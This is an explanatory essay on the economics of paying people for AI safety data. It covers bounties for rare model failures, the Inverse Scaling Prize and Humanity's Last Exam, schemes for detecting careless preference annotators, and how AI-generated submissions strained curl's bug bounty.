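The calculation so far assumes that false items pass only by chance. But contributors who see which items earn money can work out what kind of false item tends to pass. Suppose that, in the 1 per cent case, a fifth of false submissions are now of a kind that passes 60 per cent of the time, while the rest still pass 5 per cent of the time. The check then passes 16 per cent of all false items, and only about 5 per cent of accepted items are real.

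Guessing can pay better than honest searching. If a bounty pays $100 for a failure that takes five hours to find, and the check wrongly rejects one real find in ten, an honest searcher averages $18 an hour. Someone who submits a plausible guess every ten minutes, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, averages $30 an hour.

As with the template variations, a higher price doesn't help. If a failure takes five hours to find, honest work pays better than guessing only when the buyer wrongly accepts fewer than 3 per cent of guesses. If it takes fifty hours, the limit is 0.3 per cent, so the buyer needs a better check just as real examples become scarcer. The other option is to charge for rejected items. In the five-hour case, a charge of $2.20 per rejection would bring the guesser's earnings just below the honest searcher's, while costing the honest searcher only a few cents an hour.

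The share of submissions that are real depends on the payment scheme as well as on how rare the failure is. If guessing pays better, people will guess more and honest searchers may leave. A buyer who started with 1 per cent real items may then end up with 0.1 per cent.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

When a contest has large prizes and few entries, the organiser can check each claim closely. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes one such contest, which looked for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. These tasks are unusual because larger models generally do better.

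One winning entry inserted the word "not" into ordinary quiz questions. When small models had to complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon", their answers were close to random. Many larger models chose "dog", apparently because they had learned what a beagle is but missed the negation.

The contest offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. Each entry needed at least 300 examples, so a single striking failure wasn't enough. Entrants also had to explain why the type of failure they submitted mattered.

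McKenzie and colleagues point out that anyone could easily cheat by swapping the answers to simple true-or-false questions. Larger models would know more of the true answers and so score worse. To guard against this, crowdworkers checked a sample of the answers in each entry. They checked at least 50 examples from each winning task and agreed with 98 to 100 per cent of the answers.

Entrants could also test their examples on OpenAI's GPT-3 models while preparing them, so they might have kept only those that exploited a quirk of GPT-3. The organisers therefore ran each entry on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. They also considered whether the effect would still appear if somebody rebuilt the task from its description.

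The contest received 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes, one more than planned, and none won a higher prize. Many of the tasks showed the effect, but their authors hadn't sufficiently demonstrated that it would cause harm in the real world. The organisers awarded $55,000 of a possible $250,000.

Not all of the failures lasted. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on a Google model trained with about five times as much computation as any in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it improved throughout. The largest model still did poorly on several of those six. But a buyer who pays for rare failures of today's model can't assume they will learn much from them about the next one.

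### Humanity's Last Exam

Close checking is harder when there are thousands of items and each requires an expert. Humanity's Last Exam also paid people for items that models get wrong, though it is only an analogy because it tests academic knowledge rather than safety.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors, describes how the organisers collected questions for the exam. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Several leading models first tried to answer each question, and it went to human reviewers only if the models failed or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions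 that passed this test, and the organisers published 2,500 after two rounds of expert review.

A question with a wrong official answer is very likely to pass the model test, because a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong. Suppose that 4 per cent of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and that all of these passed. They would make up 2,800 of the 13,000 questions, or 22 per cent. This could happen without anyone gaming the check, because honest mistakes pass as easily as deliberate ones.

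*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used the same effect to find mistakes in statistics exams. The researchers picked out the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly and compared them with the original exam materials. Two questions, both from the same high-school exam, had wrong official answers. Others were simply difficult, or depended on an image or an earlier question.

Several audits have found many errors in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research company FutureHouse judged about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers to be incorrect or misleading, based on the published literature. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. Scale AI later found an error rate of 18 per cent in its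 own check. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had incorrect or physically impossible answers.

The auditors also had to decide what counts as an error. The answer to one physics question, about how long a material lasts under repeated stress, depends on an assumed maximum number of cycles. The official answer assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that assumes one million gets no credit for a reasonable answer. *HLE-Verified* (2026) classifies defects in the questions and worked solutions as well as in the answers, and it counts a question as defective if it leaves out necessary information.

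The audits don't show how many of these errors are due to the model test. Nobody has published the error rate among questions that the models answered correctly, and experts probably make more mistakes when they write harder questions. Still, any errors left in the answer key will account for a growing share of apparent failures as models improve. If the key is wrong for 18 per cent of the 2,500 published questions, that is 450 questions. A model that answers 60 per cent of the others correctly will appear to fail 1,270 questions, and the key is wrong for 35 per cent of those. If the model answers 90 per cent of the others correctly, that share rises to 69 per cent. These figures assume that the model never gives the same wrong answer as the question's author.

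About a month after announcing the exam, and before these audits, Scale AI offered a second bounty, for people who found major errors in the questions. If several people reported the same error, only the first would be rewarded. The base rate is much higher here. Suppose people chose questions to report at random, and 18 per cent of those questions were wrong. About 80 per cent of the reports accepted by the check from the earlier example would still be correct.

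### Searching by algorithm

A buyer with a large collection of unlabelled items can use an algorithm to choose which ones people should check. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents such a method for finding errors that a model makes with high confidence. The buyer needs only the model's answer and its confidence for each item, not knowledge of how the model works or what data its developer used.

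In their main example, they trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of cats that weren't black. It learned to rely on colour, so it confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The algorithm first sorts the pictures that the classifier is confident are cats into groups with similar features and confidence scores. It buys a label for one picture from each group, and then keeps choosing the group with the highest value of

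*u* + √(2 log *N* / *n*)

where *u* is the average value of the labels bought from that group so far, *n* is the number of those labels, and *N* is the total for all groups. A label is worth 1 if it reveals an error and 0 if it doesn't, minus a small charge for the cost of obtaining it. The second term favours groups that the algorithm has hardly tried. After 100 labels, it adds 1.36 for a group with five labels but only 0.43 for a group with fifty. The full method also gives less weight to older labels, because a group contains fewer unchecked items after each purchase.

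On the pictures, the algorithm used much of its budget on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and less on white cats, which the classifier usually got right. It did better than choosing pictures at random, those with the lowest confidence, or those least like the training data. On a set of book reviews, an existing algorithm of the same type was slightly better at choosing between the groups. The tests rather favoured the method, because in three of the four datasets the researchers had created the blind spots themselves by leaving whole groups out of the training data. They acknowledge that it would do no better than a blind search if the available features couldn't distinguish the errors from other items.

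Suppose there are three large groups, in which 2, 2 and 20 per cent of the items are errors. A buyer who spreads 300 labels evenly across the groups can expect to find 24 errors, but could expect about 53 by labelling twenty items from each group and then using the other 240 labels on the third. Concentrating the search also eases the base-rate problem. With the check from the earlier example, 82 per cent of the errors accepted from the third group would be real, compared with 27 per cent in the first two.

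The people who label the pictures have no reason to invent errors, because they can earn the same whether the picture shows a cat or a dog, but they can still be careless. The algorithm can also keep choosing similar pictures, because it assigns the hundredth white dog the same value as the first. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest reducing the value of each kind of error once the buyer has enough examples, much as Ipeirotis proposed paying players less for errors of a known kind.

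An algorithm of this type can find only failures that are already in the collection. For a chatbot, the buyer could search records of real conversations, but those won't contain an attack that nobody has tried yet. The buyer would also need a substitute for the confidence score, since a chatbot answers with text rather than a choice between "cat" and "dog".

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two methods. An algorithm finds simple rules that approximate how the model reaches its confident predictions, and workers see a rule and try to think of an example that contradicts it. If the rule were that white animals are cats, a worker could think of a white dog even if the collection contained none.

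## How can careless preference judgments be detected and discouraged?

A careless preference judgment is harder to spot than a wrong image label. If someone labels a dog as a cat, the buyer can look at the picture and see the mistake. But someone who chooses between two chatbot answers at random will pick the more popular one half the time, and when they pick the other, they look like a careful reader with an unusual opinion.

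Suppose 70 per cent of careful annotators prefer an answer that advises checking the label on the vitamin bottle, and 30 per cent prefer one that simply says yes. Annotators who click at random will choose each answer about half the time. A buyer can see that difference across hundreds of judgments, but can tell very little about an individual annotator from one judgment, or even ten.

### Shortcuts and unstable opinions

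Annotators can also save effort by following a rule, such as always picking the longer answer or the more confident-sounding one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists both in its table of common errors in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and people may prefer a wrong answer because it is fluent. Rules like these are harder to catch than random clicking because they often give the right result.

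There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how often annotators pick the longer answer without reading. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) explains that reward models come to favour long answers because length correlates with the qualities people want, but that would also happen if every annotator read everything and sincerely liked detail. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, cite noise rates above 20 per cent in many preference datasets, but noise includes honest mistakes.

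There is better evidence on how unstable people's judgments are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores people gave when they rated the same thing, or nearly the same thing, more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent). The median annotator's share was 56 per cent. Both figures can be right only if the less consistent annotators had few pairs each, so the 56 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks.

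Some annotators gave very different scores to the same item, or to two items with the same meaning. One annotator scored a chatbot's greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts rated for harmfulness, another annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. For pairs of prompts in that dataset with the same meaning, 17 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

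Carelessness explains only part of the inconsistency in people's ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues report that it persists among people who pass attention checks, and argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot. One annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These are ratings of single items, and the researchers accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes easier.

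Dropping the inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that inconsistency is a bias towards leniency. But carelessness could also look like leniency if most of the prompts deserve a rating above 50, because someone who rates at random averages 50. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is also perfectly consistent. The researchers leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

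### Checking against an expert or against the same person

Liu, Wang and colleagues model an annotator who reads a share *η* of comparisons carefully and chooses at random on the rest. The buyer wants to know *η* but sees only the choices.

The usual approach is to have an expert judge some of the same comparisons. The annotator and the expert will agree with probability

(1 + *cη*)/2

where *c* is the average of 4(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½), *p* is the chance that a careful annotator would pick the first answer, and *q* is the chance that the expert would. If both chances are 90 per cent, *c* is 0.64, and a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 82 per cent of the time. If both are 60 per cent, *c* is only 0.04, and the careful annotator agrees 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for somebody tossing a coin. The buyer would need about 2,500 checks before that gap was twice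 the size of the typical error in measuring it.

Real data can be nearly as bad. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many comparisons a tester would have to inspect in four preference datasets, making the task easier by assuming that the tester already knew what share of people preferred each answer. Three of the four datasets required between 100 and 500 comparisons. If an annotator makes 1,000 judgments a week, a buyer who can afford to have experts redo several hundred of them might as well hire the experts to make the judgments, although their work would need checking too.

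Their alternative is to show the annotator some comparisons twice, without warning, and count how often the two choices match. This check doesn't depend on whether other people agree with the annotator. Even a careful annotator will sometimes change their mind. If they effectively choose at random on a share *δ* of the repeats, the same formula applies with *c* equal to 1 − *δ*.

The amount that one check reveals about *η* is its Fisher information, *I*. After *n* checks, the typical error in the best estimate of *η* is about 1/√(*In*), so doubling the information in each check is as good as doubling the number of checks. Here

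*I* = *c*²/(1 − *c*²*η*²)

which gives the following for an annotator who is careful 90 per cent of the time:

| Check | *c* | Information per check |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, on comparisons where 90% prefer the same answer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Expert, on comparisons where 60% prefer the same answer | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| Repeated comparison, *δ* = 2% | 0.98 | 4.3 |
| Repeated comparison, *δ* = 20% | 0.80 | 1.3 |

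On close calls, one repeated comparison reveals as much as about 2,700 expert checks if *δ* is 2 per cent, the figure Liu, Wang and colleagues use in their main economic examples. The instability that Ghafouri and colleagues found suggests that *δ* may be much higher. But even at 20 per cent, a repeat reveals twice as much as an expert check on easy comparisons.

Repeats have a different weakness, because they rely on careless annotators choosing at random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer makes the same choice both times and scores 100 per cent, which is better than a careful annotator who sometimes changes their mind. A buyer who relied on repeats alone would pay the careless annotator the most.

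### All-or-nothing bonuses and linear pay

Once the buyer can measure how careful annotators are, it can pay them for being careful. Suppose an annotator's work includes 50 checks. The buyer could pay a $10 bonus to anyone who passes at least 45, or 20 cents for each check passed. The second scheme is linear because pay rises in proportion to measured performance.

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare the two by the buyer's shortfall, which is how much worse off the buyer is than if it could observe *η* directly. The shortfall arises because the buyer has to pay annotators extra to accept pay that depends partly on luck. With many checks, this extra is roughly proportional to the variance of their pay.

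With linear pay, the variance is *k*²/(*In*), where *k* measures how burdensome a little more care is for the annotator. The variance falls as the number of checks, *n*, grows, because luck averages out. It also falls as each check's informativeness, *I*, grows, because a more informative check needs a smaller reward to motivate the same care. The shortfall therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/(*In*), and Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of paying can make it shrink faster.

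An all-or-nothing bonus is less safe than it might seem. With enough checks, a careful annotator is almost certain to pass, and an annotator who knows this will ease off until passing is a little less certain. If they aim to be *z* standard errors above the pass mark, a little more care raises their chance of passing by about √(*In*) · *φ*(*z*), where *φ*(*z*) is the height of the bell curve and falls in proportion to e^(−*z*²/2). They stop adding care when the bonus multiplied by this gain equals the cost, *k*.

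As *n* grows, *φ*(*z*) has to shrink like 1/√(*In*) to keep the two sides equal. The bell curve falls so steeply that this takes only a small increase in *z*, which grows like √(log *n*). The chance of failing through bad luck is about *φ*(*z*)/*z*, so it shrinks like 1/√(*In* log *n*). The variance of the bonus, and with it the shortfall, shrinks at the same slow rate.

Raising the number of checks from 100 to 400 would cut the shortfall by 75 per cent with linear pay but by only about 56 per cent with an all-or-nothing bonus. These rates apply to large numbers of checks and leave out constant multipliers, so a buyer with twenty checks can't use them to choose between the schemes.

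Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii (2023) had instead found that the shortfall under all-or-nothing bonuses disappears exponentially fast. In their model, though, a worker can choose only from a fixed list of effort levels and so cannot ease off slightly. It seems more realistic to assume that an annotator can always skim one more comparison.

The argument also depends on how much annotators dislike risk. If they care only about their average pay, linear pay leaves no shortfall, however few checks there are. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, think this is a fair description of online workers, who may do dozens of small tasks a day and see their luck even out quickly. It is less convincing for someone whose weekly bonus depends on a single assessment.

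A pass mark does have the one practical advantage of letting a buyer keep effort within a chosen distance of a target, as Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), who include most of the same researchers, point out in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. With linear pay, people choose how careful to be, and a buyer who misjudges how burdensome they find being careful will get more or less care than planned.

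### Golden questions on Prolific

The checks in this model can also be golden questions, whose answers the buyer already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that a golden question should have an answer that hardly anyone would dispute and should look like all the other questions. To find candidates, they pick the comparisons on which a reward model's predictions are most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model's predictions matched the recorded human choice in more than 90 per cent of the most certain tenth of comparisons. Sentinel tasks adapt golden questions to people who work with an AI assistant, by making the assistant's suggestion deliberately wrong.

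They then recruited 90 people through Prolific, a site for finding research participants. Each person made nine comparisons, choosing the safer of two answers to a prompt, and two of the nine were golden questions. Everyone received a base payment, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both golden questions right.

For 45 people, the golden questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions, each with an added sentence identifying it as an attention check and giving the response to select. Surveys often use such instructed checks. The researchers measured work quality by accuracy on the other seven comparisons, which also had fairly clear answers.

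| Type of golden question | Accuracy of people who got both right | Accuracy of people who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Realistic questions separated good annotators from poor ones more sharply, as Liu, Cai and colleagues expected. But the gap between the two was only 4.1 points wider, which is less than a third of a question per person. If 30 people in each group had passed and 15 had failed, chance alone would typically move that difference by five or six points. Realistic questions are a reasonable choice because they are harder to spot, but this experiment adds only a little support for preferring them.

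The people who failed weren't clicking at random either, since that would have given them about 50 per cent. In the coin-toss model, someone who is always right when reading carefully has read about 62 per cent of the comparisons if they score 81 per cent overall, and about 84 per cent if they score 92 per cent.

Everyone in the experiment could earn the bonus, so the results can't show whether it made anybody more careful. They do show that people who pass golden questions tend to do better on other questions, which helps a buyer decide whose work to keep. But those who passed may have been more conscientious or better at the task, and might have done just as well for the base payment alone. To test the bonus's effect, the researchers would have needed another group that answered the same golden questions with no bonus.

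### Double or nothing

Annotators who aren't sure could say so. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the pattern of survey answers shifts dramatically when people can reply "I don't know", which suggests that many of the opinions they give without that option are guesses. But if the buyer pays for every answer, annotators have no reason to use it.

Shah and Zhou designed a payment rule to discourage careless answers. In their example, the reward starts at 10 cents and three of the questions are golden, meaning their answers are already known. Each golden question the worker answers correctly doubles the reward, each one they skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer to one reduces it to zero. A worker who answers all three correctly earns 80 cents.

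More generally, the buyer picks a confidence level *T* below which it would rather people skipped. A correct answer multiplies the reward by 1/*T*, so when someone with probability *p* of being right answers, their expected reward is multiplied by *p*/*T*. They gain if *p* is greater than *T* and lose if it is smaller. Doubling corresponds to a *T* of 50 per cent.

A 50 per cent confidence threshold is too low for preference data. With only two options, workers are always at least 50 per cent confident in their favourite, so doubling the reward for each correct answer never gives them a reason to skip. With a 75 per cent threshold, the same three golden questions and the same maximum of 80 cents, the reward would start at about 34 cents and rise by a third for each correct answer. A worker who skipped every question would keep the 34 cents, while one who guessed every answer would average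 10 cents. If the buyer instead added up a separate reward for each question, the guesser would average 40 cents.

The rule looks harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that a buyer who wants two modest things has no other choice. It wants people to answer exactly when their confidence is above *T*, and it wants to pay the minimum, here zero, to anyone whose attempted golden questions are all wrong. At a confidence of exactly *T*, answering and skipping must be equally attractive, so

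*T* · (pay if right) + (1 − *T*) · (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

Suppose a worker gets one golden question wrong and skips the others. By the second requirement, they earn nothing. If they now answer one of the questions they skipped, the right-hand side of the equation is zero and pay can't be negative, so they must earn nothing whether this answer is right or wrong. Repeating the step for each skipped question shows that one wrong answer always reduces the reward to zero.

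Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, such as identifying images and transcribing speech, with 35 workers for each combination of task and payment method. Workers under the new rule made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers who earned a fixed amount for each correct answer. When answers were combined by majority vote, the error rate was lower in most cases, often by half or more, and the cost was about the same or less. But the comparison group couldn't skip questions, so some of the improvement may have come from the option to skip rather than the payment rule. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary, partly because workers can't be expected to work out the best response to an unfamiliar rule in a few minutes.

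### Paying people to agree

Peer prediction compares annotators with one another, so it needs no known answers. If annotators were paid whenever they agreed, they could all answer "A" every time and collect the full amount. To prevent this, the version that *Sequential Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2017) takes from Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) subtracts the agreement that would arise anyway.

Suppose two annotators have judged one comparison in common and several others separately. If *a* and *b* are the shares of the separate comparisons on which each of them answered "A", the bonus for the shared comparison is

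(1 if they agree, 0 if they don't) − [*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)]

The part in square brackets is how often their answers to unrelated comparisons would match. If both always answer "A", then *a* and *b* are 1, the bracketed part is 1, and the bonus is 1 − 1 = 0. They earn money for agreeing only if their agreement depends on which comparison they were looking at.

In this invented example, the buyer shows the two answers in random order and multiplies the bonus by $1. Honest annotators agree on 80 per cent of shared comparisons.

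| What people do | Agreement on the same comparison | Agreement across different comparisons | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges honestly | 80% | 50% | 30 cents |
| Everyone always answers "A" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Everyone tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One person always answers "A" and the rest are honest | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Everyone reports the opposite of their opinion | 80% | 50% | 30 cents |
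| Everyone picks the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 50 cents |

Liu and Chen discuss several of these cases. Reversing every answer pays as well as honesty if everyone does it, but that would take an unlikely conspiracy. Answering at random can persist once it starts, because someone who reads carefully earns nothing extra when their answers are compared with random ones. In their model, people still earn at least as much when everyone makes an honest effort as when everyone follows any other shared strategy.

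That result doesn't hold when people can pick the longer answer, because the theory assumes that they learn about a comparison only by judging it, and anyone can see at a glance which answer is longer. If everyone picks the longer answer, they agree perfectly and earn more than they would by reading. One person who does this among honest colleagues earns less per comparison. If honest people prefer the longer answer 65 per cent of the time, that person averages 15 cents instead of 30, but could probably get through many more comparisons in an hour.

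Liu and Chen also show how a buyer could estimate accuracy from agreement alone. If each annotator is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, two of them agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 80 per cent then implies that each is right about 89 per cent of the time. But annotators who all pick the longer answer would always agree, so their mistakes would not be independent and the same calculation would wrongly put their accuracy at 100 per cent.

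Preference data poses a further difficulty, because comparisons that share an answer aren't independent tasks. If most people prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they will probably prefer X to Z as well. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment rule on this pattern. Suppose an annotator prefers X to Y. The buyer finds a second annotator who compared a third answer, Z, with Y, and another who compared Z with X. If X really is better than Y, Z is more likely to beat Y than to beat X. The first annotator therefore earns 2 units if Z beat Y but lost to X, loses 2 if Z lost to Y but beat X, and earns nothing otherwise. If everyone answers without looking, these payments average zero. The buyer can raise all payments by the same amount so that nobody owes money.

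Chen and colleagues tested this on existing data, in which people had ranked ten kinds of sushi, by calculating what 249 of them would have earned. More than 75 per cent would have received a positive payment for their real preferences, compared with about half for random answers. They had picked people likely to have similar tastes: women aged 30 to 49, mostly from the same part of Japan, who had spent more than five minutes on the ranking. Nobody was trying to earn the payment, so we can't tell from this test how people would respond to it.

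Peer prediction also works less well with all-or-nothing bonuses. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the usual guarantees apply to average scores. An annotator who needs a score above some cut-off may do better with a strategy that lowers their average score but raises their chance of clearing the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues found that no existing method avoids this problem without strong assumptions, and they propose one that does for questions with two possible answers.

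### Honest disagreement

A careful annotator with minority tastes can fail a check. Buyers who use golden questions can reduce this risk by choosing only clear cases and setting a sensible pass mark. Suppose careful annotators choose the official answer 95 per cent of the time. If the buyer requires 20 correct answers out of 20, only 36 per cent of them will pass. If the buyer requires at least 16, more than 99 per cent will pass, along with about one in 170 people who guess. The double-or-nothing rule allows no wrong answers, so most careful annotators would lose their whole reward if it were used with 20 golden questions like these.

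Checks that use only clear cases don't test how annotators handle close ones. An annotator who reads both answers and picks the better one when the choice is obvious will pass, even if they click at random when it isn't. Repeated comparisons do test close calls, and they don't penalise unusual tastes, but they can't detect someone who consistently applies the wrong criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. Each may be consistent, so the buyer would have to study how annotators understand the instructions to discover the difference.

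Peer prediction works least well for minority opinions, because an annotator who knows that most people will disagree can earn more by reporting the majority's view. Chen and colleagues accept that their rule may fail where opinion is polarised, as in politics, but they think people agree widely enough about the quality of chatbot answers. They also report that the rule still worked when they relaxed their selection of sushi eaters. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) addresses the problem more generally. It describes the assumption that everyone starts with the same expectations as the biggest barrier to using peer prediction, and proves that a large and diverse enough pool can make up for differences in those expectations. The paper applies the method to language models, so it is still unclear whether a pool of paid annotators would be large and diverse enough.

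Safety data contains a lot of this disagreement. Whether an answer about drugs or protest tactics is harmful depends partly on a person's values, so a scheme that rewards guessing the majority's view would hide differences the buyer may need to know about.

### Collusion and leaked questions

People find ways to exploit payment for agreement. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) in which Mechanical Turk workers repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game. The researchers showed them what they could earn, and the players soon settled on untruthful answers that paid better. The review also reports a comparison in which people answered more truthfully without such an incentive. Many people are honest by default, and a payment rule can lead them to answer dishonestly.

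Chen and colleagues' rule doesn't stop annotators from always picking the longer answer. Ranking answers by length produces perfectly consistent comparisons, so it earns at least as much as honest but imperfect judgment. Defenders of the newer rules can answer that always giving the same response no longer pays, and Chen and colleagues add that any more profitable scheme in which people play different roles would need complicated coordination. But annotators don't need to coordinate to pick the longer answer, since each of them can think of it alone.

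Golden questions can catch annotators who simply pick the longer answer, provided that the shorter answer is often correct. A buyer who uses a reward model to select the questions should check this, because a model that has learned to favour length will tend to give its most confident scores to pairs in which the better answer is also longer. An annotator could then pass nearly every time by picking the longer answer without reading either.

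Golden questions also lose their value if annotators learn which ones they are. Suppose 10 of 100 comparisons are golden and someone posts a list of them in a group chat. An annotator with the list can answer those ten correctly, click at random on the other ninety, and earn the full bonus under either an all-or-nothing or a linear scheme. Even without a list, annotators who compare notes may notice that certain questions recur. Alessandro Checco, Jo Bates and Gianluca Demartini published an attack on golden questions in 2018, and Liu, Cai and colleagues cite it when they recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions. Software makes the first selection, so a buyer can also replace the questions fairly cheaply.

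Repeated comparisons have no official answers to leak, though an annotator who recognises one can make the same choice again. *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests another check that needs no answer key. The buyer shows answers from two models, one known to be better, and sees how often the annotator prefers the better model's answer. The weaker model will sometimes give the better answer, so the buyer has to judge people on many comparisons. But every comparison between the two models serves as a check, so an annotator can't save effort by working out which ones count.

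## What changes when contributors can use AI to do the work?

An annotator who pastes two answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict can pass most of these checks without reading either answer. The chatbot will usually get clear-cut golden questions right, and will often give the same verdict when a comparison is repeated. Annotators who use the same chatbot will also tend to agree with one another, so paying for agreement rewards all of them.

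AI can also make guessing more profitable when contributors are paid by bounty. In the earlier example of a $100 bounty, honest searching earned $18 an hour and guessing earned $30. If a chatbot cuts the time for each guess from ten minutes to one, guessing earns $300 an hour. Honest work then pays better only if the check wrongly accepts fewer than 0.3 per cent of guesses, compared with 3 per cent without the chatbot.

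AI may speed up honest searching too. If it cuts the search from five hours to half an hour, the honest searcher earns $180 an hour and the limit goes back up to 3 per cent. But the same hours of work then produce ten times as many submissions that somebody has to check.

Checking work can cost far more than submitting it. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security, a security software company, in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 possible flaws, or about 9 cents each. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, or about $36 each. The half-hour is an assumption, but Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, says his own team needs hours or days for each report.

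### How often do crowdworkers use AI?

Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) used a classifier and a record of keystrokes to estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on Mechanical Turk had summarised a text with a language model. Xu and Malkin (2026) note in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that summarising isn't typical of survey work and is something chatbots do well.

Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected AI use in under 10 per cent of 50 people on Prolific and over 80 per cent of 49 people on Mechanical Turk, but had no way to confirm it. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign of it, but a fall from at most four people to none could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse.

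The newest estimate is much lower and comes from direct observation. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched these with the times of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT supplied some of the content for 1 per cent of the submissions, and this share did not detectably increase over time.

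About 68 per cent of the workers had used ChatGPT in this way at least once, but they averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so they had many chances to. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11 per cent of those asked directly said they had used AI on a study. The estimate was 14 per cent with an indirect method, in which people report how many statements on a list are true without saying which.

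Twenty-one of the 408 workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. A few people often supply most of a safety dataset, so if one of them relies on a chatbot, the effect on the dataset can be large even when few workers use AI.

Workers risked little by using AI, because researchers approved 99.6 per cent of assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7 per cent of the rest. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were paid even when the instructions clearly banned AI, in all 60 cases with a payment decision. Prolific's optional AI detector screens only open-ended answers, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, as preference data does.

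The 1 per cent figure may be too low, because it covers only ChatGPT, and three-quarters of the workers also used another chatbot at least monthly. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user. AI use was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, so it may be more common in safety work, but none of these studies measured that.

### The curl bug bounty

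The best-documented case of AI's effect on a bounty comes from software security. The software tool curl, which has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices, used to pay people who reported vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The bounty resembled a scheme for buying rare-case examples, because real vulnerabilities were scarce and experts had to check each report.

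Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, credits the curl bug bounty, which began in April 2019, with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for over $100,000 in rewards, or roughly $1,150 each. In most years, more than 15 per cent of reports were real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent.

curl's rewards for security reports ranged from $500 to $10,000, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg. AI had made it almost effortless to try for one. A report from May 2025 described a new way to attack curl, but the supposedly faulty function didn't exist and the debugging tool output was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it. Several members of curl's seven-person security team usually had to assess each report, as Stenberg (2025) explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*.

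Obvious AI junk explains only part of the decline. It made up about a fifth of submissions by July 2025, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post on Stenberg's blog. Adding that much junk to the usual mix would lower the share of confirmed reports only from 15 to 12 per cent. People were also sending more poor reports that didn't look AI-generated, though Stenberg often suspected they were.

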